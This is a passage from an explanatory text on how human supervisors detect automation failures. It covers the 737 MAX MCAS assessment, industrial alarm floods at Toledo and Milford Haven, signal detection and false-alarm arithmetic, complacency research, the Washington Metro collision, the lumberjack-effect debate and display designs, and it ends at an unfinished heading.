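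The crew noticed the problem, diagnosed it and chose the right action, but each second of trim before the cut-out made that action harder to complete. A correct diagnosis can therefore come too late even while the aircraft is still flying level.

### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Before an aircraft is certified, its manufacturer lists what could go wrong and grades each hazard by severity. The grade determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Boeing graded unwanted MCAS trim in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". In Boeing's scheme, "major" covers hazards that reduce control or increase workload.

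According to the NTSB, the grade rested on four assumptions about the crew. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary control movements, without a special procedure. Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength. Pilots would immediately trim out the extra force. They would also follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and the assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

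Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose go down. In 2016, after extending MCAS to lower speeds, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again and gave it the same grade.

The simulator did not reproduce a false angle of attack, so the column did not shake and no disagreement messages appeared. Boeing explained that it was studying how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause. This has a clear advantage, since one test can stand in for every fault that might move the stabiliser. But it is valid only if pilots are as likely to recognise the movement when it comes with other alerts as when it comes alone:

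P(recognise | trim) = P(recognise | trim, shaking column, disagreement messages)

The test measured the left-hand side, but Boeing had no measurement of the right-hand side, which the aircraft depended on, at least for this fault.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It also concluded that manufacturers need a standard method for checking their assumptions about those responses, and that aircraft should indicate to pilots more clearly which action to take first. In a 1996 report, the FAA had observed that secondary warnings on some aircraft made it hard to identify the primary failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. American rules already required alerts to be understandable when several came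 on together.

The simulator test left out the alerts, but it is less certain how much the alerts delayed the crews. The evidence is three flights, each with a different crew, and the crew from Denpasar stopped the trim despite a shaking column and the same messages. KNKT lists the repeated MCAS activations and the many radio calls alongside the alerts as reasons why the Lion Air crew had difficulty. KNKT also reports that instructors had criticised the first officer's manual flying and awareness in several earlier checks. He had still passed as fit to fly, and a safety assessment that relies on pilots has to allow for the full range of licensed pilots. A simulator comparison with and without the alerts could separate these influences, but the NTSB did not report one.

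The NTSB (2019) sent seven recommendations to the head of the FAA and asked for a response within 90 days. They called on the FAA to:

1. require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX hazards for which it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking account of every alert that might accompany them, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed
2. require the same of manufacturers for all other airliners certified in the United States
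3. notify foreign regulators of the requirement for other airliners and encourage them to consider it
4. develop tools for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to dangerous failures
5. write those tools into the certification rules and guidance
6. develop design standards for diagnostic systems that make failure indications clearer and put them in order of priority
7. require airliners to carry such systems.

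In his testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the NTSB, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019) adds that KNKT's final report repeated all seven. Regulators' later changes belong with the discussion of displays and training.

The first three recommendations address one assumption. The last two are more ambitious, since a system that picks out the most urgent action must work out at least roughly what has failed. It would also depend on sensors, and a faulty one could make it pick the wrong action.

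### Air France 447

The NTSB compared the crews' situation with that of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The initial fault was again in the air data. The pitot probes, which are used to measure airspeed, became blocked, and a series of failure messages followed on the central monitoring display. The French investigators, the BEA, concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the messages or connect what they were reading with the right procedure.

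The Airbus had a central screen for failure messages, while 737 crews had to compare two sets of instruments. Neither arrangement identified the cause. The BEA recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for when the aircraft's own monitoring detects a specific fault, which would identify the cause instead of listing its effects.

### Alarm floods

Operators of process plants face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a control room may have thousands of alarms. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The usual threshold is ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an investigation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), compares guidance from several industry bodies. These include the International Society of Automation (ISA), which publishes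 the most widely used standard, ISA 18.2; the ASM Consortium, which specialises in abnormal situations in plants; and EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial equipment.

| Guidance | What it measures | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 18.2 (2016) | Share of time in flood, over at least 30 days | Less than about 1% |
| ASM Consortium | Rate beyond which an operator's performance suffers | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
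| ASM Consortium | Peak rate that calls for an assessment | More than 50 alarms in 10 minutes |
| EEMUA 191 | Rate after a major upset that is hard to cope with | 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes |
| EEMUA 191 | Rate at which operators will probably give up on the alarms | More than 100 alarms in 10 minutes |

A plant could meet the monthly target and still put one operator through an alarm flood for most of a shift, because one per cent of a month is about 7.2 hours.

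The threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes allows a minute for each alarm. If *a* alarms arrive per minute and the operator can deal with *h* per minute, the number still waiting after *t* minutes is (*a* − *h*)*t*. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, *a* = 3 and *h* = 1, so 20 are waiting at the end, and the one that matters may be among them.

The best-known alarm flood preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm had upset the plant that morning. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system indicated that the valve was open. HSE, the British regulator, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries. The closed valve was a simple fault, and comparing the flow into and out of the vessel would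 have exposed it, as at Texas City.

### Toledo, 2022

The flood at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 lasted much longer. The CSB counted 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. at the console for the crude oil unit and neighbouring units, an average of one every 12 seconds. From 7 a.m. until the fire that evening, the alarm rate fell below the flood threshold in only two ten-minute periods.

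The trouble began in the morning with a relief valve and an emergency shutdown in one unit, then spread. Late in the afternoon, a change in the crude oil upset the main distillation tower. A drum of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, began to overfill, and at 5:41 p.m. a board operator opened a valve that sent naphtha to another part of the plant. The naphtha filled a second tower, overflowed through a bypass pipe and ran into the fuel gas mix drum, which blends gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. Liquid in the fuel gas can put out a burner and cause an explosion in the furnace.

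The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was marked high priority, and the plant relied on a quick response to it as a safeguard. The board operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, after a second alarm for an even higher level. The console had received 55 alarms in those seven minutes, and an operator who spent a minute on each would still have had nearly 50 left.

Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, tried to empty the drum by releasing naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and both men died. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04.

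One alarm, the most frequent of the last 75 minutes, did point to the source. It signaled high flow to the fuel gas mix drum from the coker gas plant, the unit with the overflowing tower, and at 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it. Earlier, an operator had temporarily silenced two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower, which the system allowed in order to reduce nuisance alarms. Because the naphtha was escaping from that tower, silencing them removed two of the most direct signs of the cause.

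Much of the flood was repeated alarms. The console received 765 alarms in those 75 minutes, and six sources produced 47% of them. The CSB says that the refinery could have cut the repeats with simple settings, such as a short delay before an alarm can sound again. But the alarms came from 203 sources, so even if each had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 every ten minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold. The rest of the flood came from real disturbances spreading from one vessel to the next, and filtering out repeats does not show where those disturbances began.

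The CSB lists the alarm flood as a contributing factor, but says only that less burdened operators "might have" found the source. Even with a quiet console and time to investigate, they would have had to work out that a gas line was carrying liquid. The same bypass had overfilled the same drum in 2019, but the company had not effectively communicated this to its board operators. The CSB also thought that shutting the unit down, or circulating its contents without processing them, would probably have given the operators time to cope, but the refinery had no guidance on when an upset tower called for either.

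Until that day, the refinery's alarm figures had mostly looked good. In six of the seven months from January to July 2022, its console was in flood about 1% of the time or less. The share was 0.69% on 19 September and 69% on 20 September. The refinery has since begun to review floods daily as well as monthly, according to a later CSB status summary.

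## Workload, rare failures and false alarms

Whether a supervisor recognises a failure depends on the display, but also on how often failures happen, what else needs attention and how many earlier warnings were false. For example, pilots in a simulator, where people expect trouble, noticed a bank in the wrong direction that the crew of Sriwijaya Air 182 missed during a busy but routine climb.

### Sensitivity and threshold

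Signal detection theory describes how a person or device decides, from uncertain evidence, whether a signal is present. Detecting a real failure is a hit, overlooking one is a miss, and reporting a failure during normal operation is a false alarm.

Suppose the steam valve on the heated tank averages about 40% open, with a standard deviation of 10 points because the temperature of the incoming liquid varies. Scale in the coil raises the average to 60%, with the same spread. An operator who reports a scaled coil whenever the valve is more than 50% open will detect about 84% of scaled coils and wrongly report about 16% of clean ones. Raising the threshold to 60% cuts false alarms to about 2% of clean coils, but the operator misses half of the scaled ones.

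Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both takes greater sensitivity, which measures how far apart the two conditions look compared with their spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In this example d′ is 2. If a second display shows the temperature of the incoming liquid, the operator can allow for cold deliveries. If that halves the spread, d′ rises to 4, and a threshold of 50% gives 2% misses and 2% false alarms.

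The theory also identifies the threshold that costs least in the long run. The operator should report a failure when the reading is at least β times as likely with a failure as without one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the base rate, meaning how often failures occur before anyone takes the evidence into account. The table applies this to the first version of the tank, without the second display, for a miss that costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

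| Base rate of scaled coils | Best threshold | Scaled coils caught | Clean coils wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 38% open | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% open | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62% open | 44% | 2% |

The valve and the display are the same in every row. Operators don't do this calculation at a console, but experience shifts their thresholds in the same direction, so an operator at a well-run plant who overlooks a scaled coil may have been using a sensible threshold. Workload mainly affects sensitivity. When a busy operator glances at the valve but skips the second display, d′ falls back to 2.

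### Steady automation and divided attention

Human factors researchers use "complacency" to mean checking a machine too seldom because one assumes it is working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a study in which 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range.

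*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is an earlier account that gives the design and results for 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the routine caught one, a red light came on and it corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to press a key.

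For half of the steady group, the routine always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for the other half it always caught 9 (56.25%). For the varying group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the varying group did significantly better in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, the varying group caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while the steady group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the steady group improved but did not catch up with the varying group.

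Meeting more failures apparently does not explain the varying group's advantage. Participants with the steadily poor routine had seven malfunctions to catch every ten minutes, against an average of 4.5 for the varying group, yet they did no better than those with the steadily good routine. This comparison is weak, because each steady subgroup had only about six of the 24 participants, but it suggests that whether reliability changed mattered more than how high it was.

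When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was steady or varied. The gauges were therefore readable enough, and people with other tasks probably missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. They had some reason to look elsewhere, since the researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, while also warning them that the routine was imperfect.

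In their 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one and the supervisor shifts attention to the tasks that seem to need it. They concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. Their account explains the results better than laziness or blind trust would, but it does not establish how much checking is enough. Without that standard, supervisors can be called complacent simply because they were looking at a different gauge when the automation failed.

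Failures in these experiments came far more often than they do at work. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in 1996 by giving each participant a single failure to find. People were more likely to miss it if they had other tasks or if it came late in the session. Other researchers have found that people often miss the first failure of an automatic system but do better with later ones. An experiment with dozens of failures therefore probably makes supervisors look more alert than they would be at work, where the first failure may be the only one.

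A quiet job can also be tiring. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Desmond, Hancock and Monette describe 40 people who each drove a simulator for 40 minutes by hand and 40 minutes under automatic control. Both drives left them more bored and less motivated, though driving by hand caused more physical fatigue. When the automation failed and the car veered, they steered less accurately over the next 20 seconds than they did after an equally strong gust of wind while driving by hand. The difference remained in a second study of 11 drivers who kept their hands on the wheel. Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that more recent studies of partly automated cars have produced conflicting results on whether the automation changes drivers' mental workload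 at all.

### Why most alarms can be false

Designers often add an alarm so that people do not have to watch continuously. The alarm has its own threshold and sensitivity, and a low base rate of failures affects it too.

Suppose that a plant fails in one of every 1,000 hours. Its alarm detects 95% of failures and sounds falsely in 2% of normal hours. In 100,000 hours there are 100 failures, and the alarm detects 95 of them. There are also 99,900 normal hours, and the alarm sounds in 1,998 of those. Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are true, or about 4.5%. In general,

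P(failure | alarm) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is again the base rate. An operator who checks every alarm will make 21 useless checks for each real failure. One who ignores them all will be right about 95% of the time, and day-to-day experience will seem to confirm that ignoring them is safe.

The designer can raise the alarm's threshold. In the next table, only the threshold changes, and the sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 3.7).

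| False alarm rate | Failures detected | Share of alarms that are true | False alarms in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1% | 9,990 |
| 2% | 95% | 4.5% | 1,998 |
| 0.5% | 87% | 15% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 73% | 42% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 83% | 10 |

An alarm strict enough that most of its alerts are true misses about half of the failures. An engineer who looks only at the detection rate will prefer the alarm in the first row, although an operator could hardly use it.

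Parasuraman and Hancock, in another chapter of the volume that Scerbo and Mouloua edited, work through the same problem for devices that warn drivers of a collision. They imagine a very good detector with a d′ of 5 that catches 99.2% of impending collisions and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. If one event in 1,000 is an impending collision, only one warning in six is true, and this falls to one in 50 if impending collisions are one event in 10,000.

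They also take a base rate from measurements of 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a motorway in Albuquerque, New Mexico. A simulation based on those data gave an estimate of 173 crashes per million stops by the leading vehicle. At that rate, if a detector caught 99.99% of impending collisions and had a false alarm rate of 0.01%, about one in three of its alarms would still be false. The estimate is rough because real drivers usually brake in time, and nobody knows how many dangerous situations the recorded traffic would have produced without their reactions.

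Parasuraman and Hancock recommend setting the alarm threshold to achieve a chosen share of true alarms. They think this share has to be above half for people to pay attention, and they cite evidence that when it is low, people are less willing to act on an alarm and slower when they do. Their method requires the designer to know the base rate of failures, which can only be guessed for a new machine whose failures nobody has yet seen.

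The arithmetic also treats every alarm as equally informative, but experienced operators can sometimes tell which alarms are more likely to be real. If a particular alarm is false mostly during start-up, the same alarm during a steady night shift deserves more attention than the overall 4.5% implies. An operator can use that difference only if the false alarms follow a pattern and the operator has had time to learn it.

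### The Washington Metro collision

Washington's Metrorail divided each line into sections and used electrical circuits in the track to detect trains. A train's wheels connected the two rails, which changed the signal in that section's circuit. The automatic control system used these signals to send each train a speed that kept it a safe distance from the one ahead.

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) defines two ways a track circuit can fail. An "always-reporting block" indicates a train when none is there, a false alarm that makes the system hold trains back unnecessarily. A "non-reporting block" indicates an empty track when a train is present, a miss that may lead the system to send another train into the same place.

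On 22 June 2009, train 214 stopped near Fort Totten station in a section of track whose circuit did not detect it. The NTSB explains that the control system should have sent the following train, train 112, speeds that kept it clear of train 214. Because train 214 was missing from its data, the system did not slow train 112, which hit the back of train 214 just before 5 p.m. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112, and ambulances took 52 others to hospital.

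A screen in the control centre showed which circuits were reporting trains. A row of solid red blocks represented a train, and separate icons marked circuits that falsely reported one. The NTSB reproduces an example from the line beside Fort Totten that shows two false reports at once. Circuit trouble was routine, and most of it caused delays rather than danger. A real loss of detection looked to the staff like another familiar fault. The NTSB thought that the low priority managers gave to train control malfunctions had probably influenced how technicians, controllers and train operators responded to them.

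Controllers who treated circuit faults as a nuisance would have been right nearly every time. But some faults can hide a train, while others only delay one, and grouping them together leads controllers to regard the dangerous kind as harmless. By the formula for β, the threshold for action should be much lower for the dangerous kind, even if it is much rarer.

False alarms only partly explain why the fault lasted. Workers had installed a new component in the circuit on 17 June and tested it the next day. The NTSB found that a correctly performed test on either day would have shown that the circuit was failing to detect trains. In the test, workers lay a conductor across the rails to mimic a train's wheels, but they had not placed it as the procedure required. After a near collision at Rosslyn, Virginia, in 2005, the railway had also developed a better test, but it never adopted it across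 the system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Communicator* (2011), a case study, lists the railway's lack of a safety culture among the major contributing factors. Fewer false alarms might have made the fault stand out in the control centre, but a proper test would have found it without relying on staff there to notice it.

### The lumberjack effect

If supervisors check less when a machine does more, more automation could improve ordinary work but make failures worse. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They use the degree of automation as their measure, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

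The main evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with people's scores. A correlation of 1 means every step up in automation brought a higher score, and −1 means every step up brought a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
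|---|---|---|
| Performance of the main task in routine work | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after automation breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. On average, the experiments' results fit the lumberjack effect, but individual results vary a good deal, and two experiments found that awareness rose with automation.

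The effect looked much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance. It is plausible that people lose most when they stop making the choice themselves, but two experiments are weak evidence for a design rule.

In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provided little evidence about complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and one of those four used military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after taking a task back, and it was counted as showing no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept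 that the results may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested eight licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through procedures with four degrees of automation. In each scenario, they spent about half an hour testing a pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. After a disturbance, the reactor shut down automatically, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of the failure or change their workload in the way the lumberjack effect predicts. Their situation awareness, as the researchers measured it, improved with more automation.

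### The argument over the nuclear test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a proper test needed the automation to fail, and it had not. A valve in the plant stuck, but the computerised procedure that helped the crew neither broke down nor gave bad advice. Good automation might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more capable automation might help more.

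Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, agreed with most of their criticisms but not with this one. She considered the stuck valve typical of many real automation failures. The procedure could not continue because its conditions were no longer met, which Skraaning and Jamieson would class as a systemic failure. So this is partly the same disagreement about where the automation ends and the plant begins. The experiment provides good evidence about crews whose automation stops at a fault in the plant, but little about crews whose automation gives them wrong advice.

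The critics have a stronger case on situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had not understood at the time. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so the crews had to keep it in mind, and that no measure of awareness has been adequately validated for this kind of work. Even if they are right, ratings of importance don't measure what the operators knew during the failure.

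Both sets of critics also thought that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. Again they found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they estimated the statistical power of this analysis at 0.94. Power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one. Shayne Loft suggested reanalysing the experiments with Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support the absence of an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning were cautious because the answer can depend on what the analyst believes beforehand.

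The operators reported feeling more out of touch as the automation increased. Wickens and colleagues took this as support for the lumberjack effect, while Jamieson and Skraaning thought it might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system. It could also be an early sign of a problem that the study, with eight crews and four scenarios, was too small to detect.

Endsley and Jamieson and Skraaning also disagreed about workload. Endsley argued that the crews had no competing tasks, a condition in which Parasuraman's participants also did well. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that their crews had to watch the whole plant while several problems developed at once. That is work, but the tasks all concerned the same plant, and attending to one could help with another. In Parasuraman's simulation, steering a target gave participants no information about the gauges.

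Endsley attributed 58% of a collection of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation to crews who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. These cases show that experienced crews can lose track of what their automation is doing. They cannot show that more automation makes this more likely or its consequences worse, because the collection leaves out the flights on which crews recovered and the accidents that automation prevented.

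Wickens and colleagues concede that the lack of experiments with real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis, and they consider it an open question whether the findings apply to such work. Jamieson and Skraaning want supporters of the effect to either demonstrate it in realistic settings or revise it. The evidence supports treating the lumberjack effect as a reasonable warning to designers, but nobody has shown that it holds for trained crews in general or measured its size in them.

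### From novices to trained crews

Laboratory experiments with novices are most useful for finding causes. Parasuraman's participants could read the gauges when they had nothing else to do but missed failures when they had two other tasks. Training does not let a nuclear operator look at two places at once, so there is good reason to expect the same competition for attention in a control room. Some direct support comes from experienced 747 crews, who also overlooked mode changes in a full simulator.

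The students' detection rates do not transfer to trained crews. A trained crew knows which readings belong together and can divide the monitoring between several people, which should help. But its machines fail far less often than one time in eight, and it may go years without seeing a particular failure, which should hurt. The students' scores can't be used to work out which influence is greater. As Loft observed, random failures also leave participants without the knowledge of when to be suspicious, which may be a large part of expertise.

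A direct test would compare two degrees of automation by giving each trained crew one unexpected failure of the automation itself during ordinary work. It would need many crews, because after the first failure a crew is no longer unsuspecting and can contribute only one result. The nuclear experiment had eight crews in all, but researchers would need about 40 per design to distinguish reliably between a design where 80% of crews catch the failure and one where 50% do.

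## Displays, alerts and training that make failures easier to recognise

A crew can miss a failure because a controller hides it, a label is ambiguous, too many alarms sound at once, or they are busy with something else. A remedy for one of these may not help with the others, and any new display also takes some of the crew's attention.

### Showing how much the controller has left

When a controller masks a fault, the signs move from the output to the control effort, so designers could display the effort. A valve opening means little to an operator who doesn't remember what is normal, and it may be more useful to show how much further the controller could go. For the heated tank, once the readings have settled, the remaining margin in degrees is

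M = y × (100/u − 1)

where y is the displayed temperature and u is the valve opening in per cent. This gives the 120 degrees of spare heating for the clean coil and the 20 for the scaled one, which the temperature display does not distinguish. An alert set at 50 degrees would sound when the valve passed about 62%.

The margin shows the operator what the system can still do but not why it has changed, since a cold delivery reduces it too. A bad measurement also makes the margin wrong. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the formula gives 133 degrees, which looks slightly better than the figure for a healthy tank.

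On an aircraft, the equivalent display would show how much of its roll authority the autopilot is using. On Sriwijaya Air 182 the control wheel was already close to the autopilot's limit 23 seconds before the bank warning. An alert at that limit could have given the crew most of that time as extra warning. But an autopilot may briefly need a lot of roll control to enter a turn, so the designer would have to add a delay or accept false alarms. The best direct evidence that sensing control effort helps is still the Delft finding about hands on a back-driven column, although it did not come from a controlled comparison.

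### Four displays and a dead autothrottle

A display can also show whether a controller is working. *Usability Evaluation of Indicators of Energy-Related Problems in Commercial Airline Flight Decks* (Evans, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which airline crews flew a full-motion NASA simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 787. The autothrottle failed without any announcement while the aircraft was cruising or entering a holding pattern, and a message about other traffic or a change of runway distracted the crew. The researchers recorded how much speed the aircraft lost before a pilot noticed.

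| Display | Median speed lost | Approximate number of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 25 knots | 9 |
| White X marks on the speed scale when the automation is not controlling speed | 16 knots | 17 |
| Symbols near the centre of the display for flight path, speed error and acceleration | 13 knots | 5 |
| The same symbols, plus a voice that says "airspeed" | 13 knots | 14 |

The flight counts are half the number of completed questionnaires, because both pilots on each flight filled one in. The counts are small, and the first two displays were tested in a different experiment from the last two, with a different background image behind the symbols. The crews who heard the voice also had the symbols, so the medians do not separate the effect of the voice from that of the symbols.

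The X marks appeared before the aircraft had begun to slow, and some pilots saw them and corrected the problem immediately. But on two flights, nobody noticed until the column shook to warn of a stall. Several pilots asked for the marks to flash, change colour or come with a sound. The voice alert was harder to miss and repeated as the error grew, but it could not sound until the speed was off by 10 knots, a threshold the designers had chosen to prevent false alarms in turbulence.

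In every scenario, pilots rated their own situation awareness lower with the voice than with the symbols alone. Evans and colleagues suggest that the pilots corrected the speed before working out why it had dropped. That does little harm if the autothrottle has stopped working, because pushing the levers forward is the remedy whatever the cause. It would matter more if the autothrottle were still running and pulled the levers back.

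The team also recreated the failure behind Turkish Airlines 1951, with a radio altimeter that read −8 feet when the aircraft was at 1,100 feet. No crew with the symbols or the voice reached the stall warning. This is encouraging, but no crew flew this scenario with a conventional display, so the experiment cannot show how many accidents the new displays would have prevented.

### A display of what happens next

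Mode confusion needs a different remedy, because the crew can see the mode label but may not know what it implies. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposes an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that answers two of Wiener's questions by showing in simple graphics what the autoflight system is doing and what it will do next. In the altitude capture case that Degani and Heymann analysed, such a screen could show the aircraft climbing away from the altitude the crew had just entered, so the pilots would not need to know the hidden rule.

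According to Mumaw, earlier redesigns reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but the interfaces on the newest airliners have changed little. He blames economics, since airlines want their pilots to fly a new version of an aircraft on the same qualification, and a new interface adds training costs and could complicate certification. His "Plan B" is to add a screen and leave the existing controls and labels unchanged.

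NASA has tried related designs in its simulators. Shish, Young and colleagues evaluated a system that computes the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the automation's current and intended state. *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) compared a display called "Automation Does What?" with a flight deck modelled on the 787, using flight data, eye tracking and pilots' comments. Mumaw was one of the researchers.

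A forecast based on the controller's data will be wrong when the data are wrong, but it can still expose a fault if the result looks absurd. On flight 1951, a screen showing at 2,000 feet that the thrust would stay at idle until touchdown would have been much harder to mistake for an ordinary descent than the word RETARD. A smaller height error might produce a believable forecast and reassure the crew. The screen also has to follow the same rules as the autopilot, including the obscure ones, or its forecasts can mislead the crew even when the data are correct.

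### Alerts that name a cause or an action

When one fault sets off many alarms, a designer can remove the false ones at the source or tell the crew what to do first. Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX mostly remove false alarms at the source. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) describes an enhanced angle-of-attack system that inhibits false warnings, which a Boeing project pilot calls a way to reduce confusing cues.

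The new system calculates a third angle-of-attack value instead of measuring it with another sensor. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the left sensor read 74.5° and the right one about 15°. A third value near 15° would have shown that the left sensor was wrong, and the aircraft could have ignored it. The third value helps only with bad angle-of-attack data, and it helps less if the same fault also corrupts the data used to calculate it.

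An alert that names the first action could cover more kinds of fault, but it may lead pilots to act without understanding the fault, as the spoken airspeed alert may also do. In another simulator experiment, pilots with interactive procedures finished faster, took fewer steps and made fewer errors than pilots with paper checklists, but they also tended to carry out the instructions without fully understanding the problem or the consequences of their actions. This may be acceptable when the computer has picked the right procedure, but it makes the crew less likely to notice when the computer has picked the wrong one.

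### Alarms that give a probability

An on-off alarm hides how strong its evidence is. A likelihood alarm shows this, for instance with three colours. The alarm from the last section, for a plant that fails in one of every 1,000 hours, could report three levels by using three of its thresholds at once. In 100,000 hours, the operator would receive:

| Level | Alarms | Real failures | Share that are real |
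|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 49 | 83% |
| Middle | 114 | 24 | 21% |
| Low | 1,920 | 22 | 1.1% |

The sensor is no better than before and still gives 2,093 alarms, 95 of them for real failures. But 73 of those failures are now among only 173 alarms, few enough for an operator to check each one immediately. The rest can wait until the operator is less busy, if the failure allows a delay. In laboratory experiments, people with a second task have generally performed better with graded alarms than with on-off ones.

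The probabilities are accurate only if the assumed base rate is. If the plant really fails in one of every 10,000 hours, about a third of the high-level alarms are real instead of 83%. A designer who doesn't know the base rate can still rank the alarms from weak to strong evidence but should not print a percentage on them. The low level also still contains 22 real failures, which operators will probably learn to ignore.

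### Displays built around physical limits

Ecological interface design starts from the physical laws a process must obey, such as conservation of mass and energy, and displays the readings so that operators can see a violation. It is meant for failures that designers did not anticipate, which have no alarm or procedure. A broken sensor or a leak makes the readings inconsistent with one another even if each is within its normal range.

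For a vessel of liquid, the relevant law is that the level must rise whenever more flows in than out:

rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) / volume per foot of height

At Texas City, the outflow meter wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day. Even with that error, the level calculated from the flow readings would have risen by about 31 feet an hour, while the displayed level was slowly falling. An ecological display would have shown the calculated and measured levels side by side, making the gap obvious within minutes despite two faulty instruments, although it would not have shown which instrument to trust.

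Some early tests used a simulated fossil-fuel power plant and student participants, so it was unclear whether the displays would help professionals. The universities of Toronto and Waterloo and the Halden laboratory therefore tested the displays with licensed operators in a nuclear simulator. The displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while the operators were detecting the problem, but gave no consistent advantage where a procedure existed. This fits the purpose of the design, but it also means that a plant pays for a detailed analysis of its own physics, new screens and retraining to be better prepared for rare events.

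### Does more transparency help?

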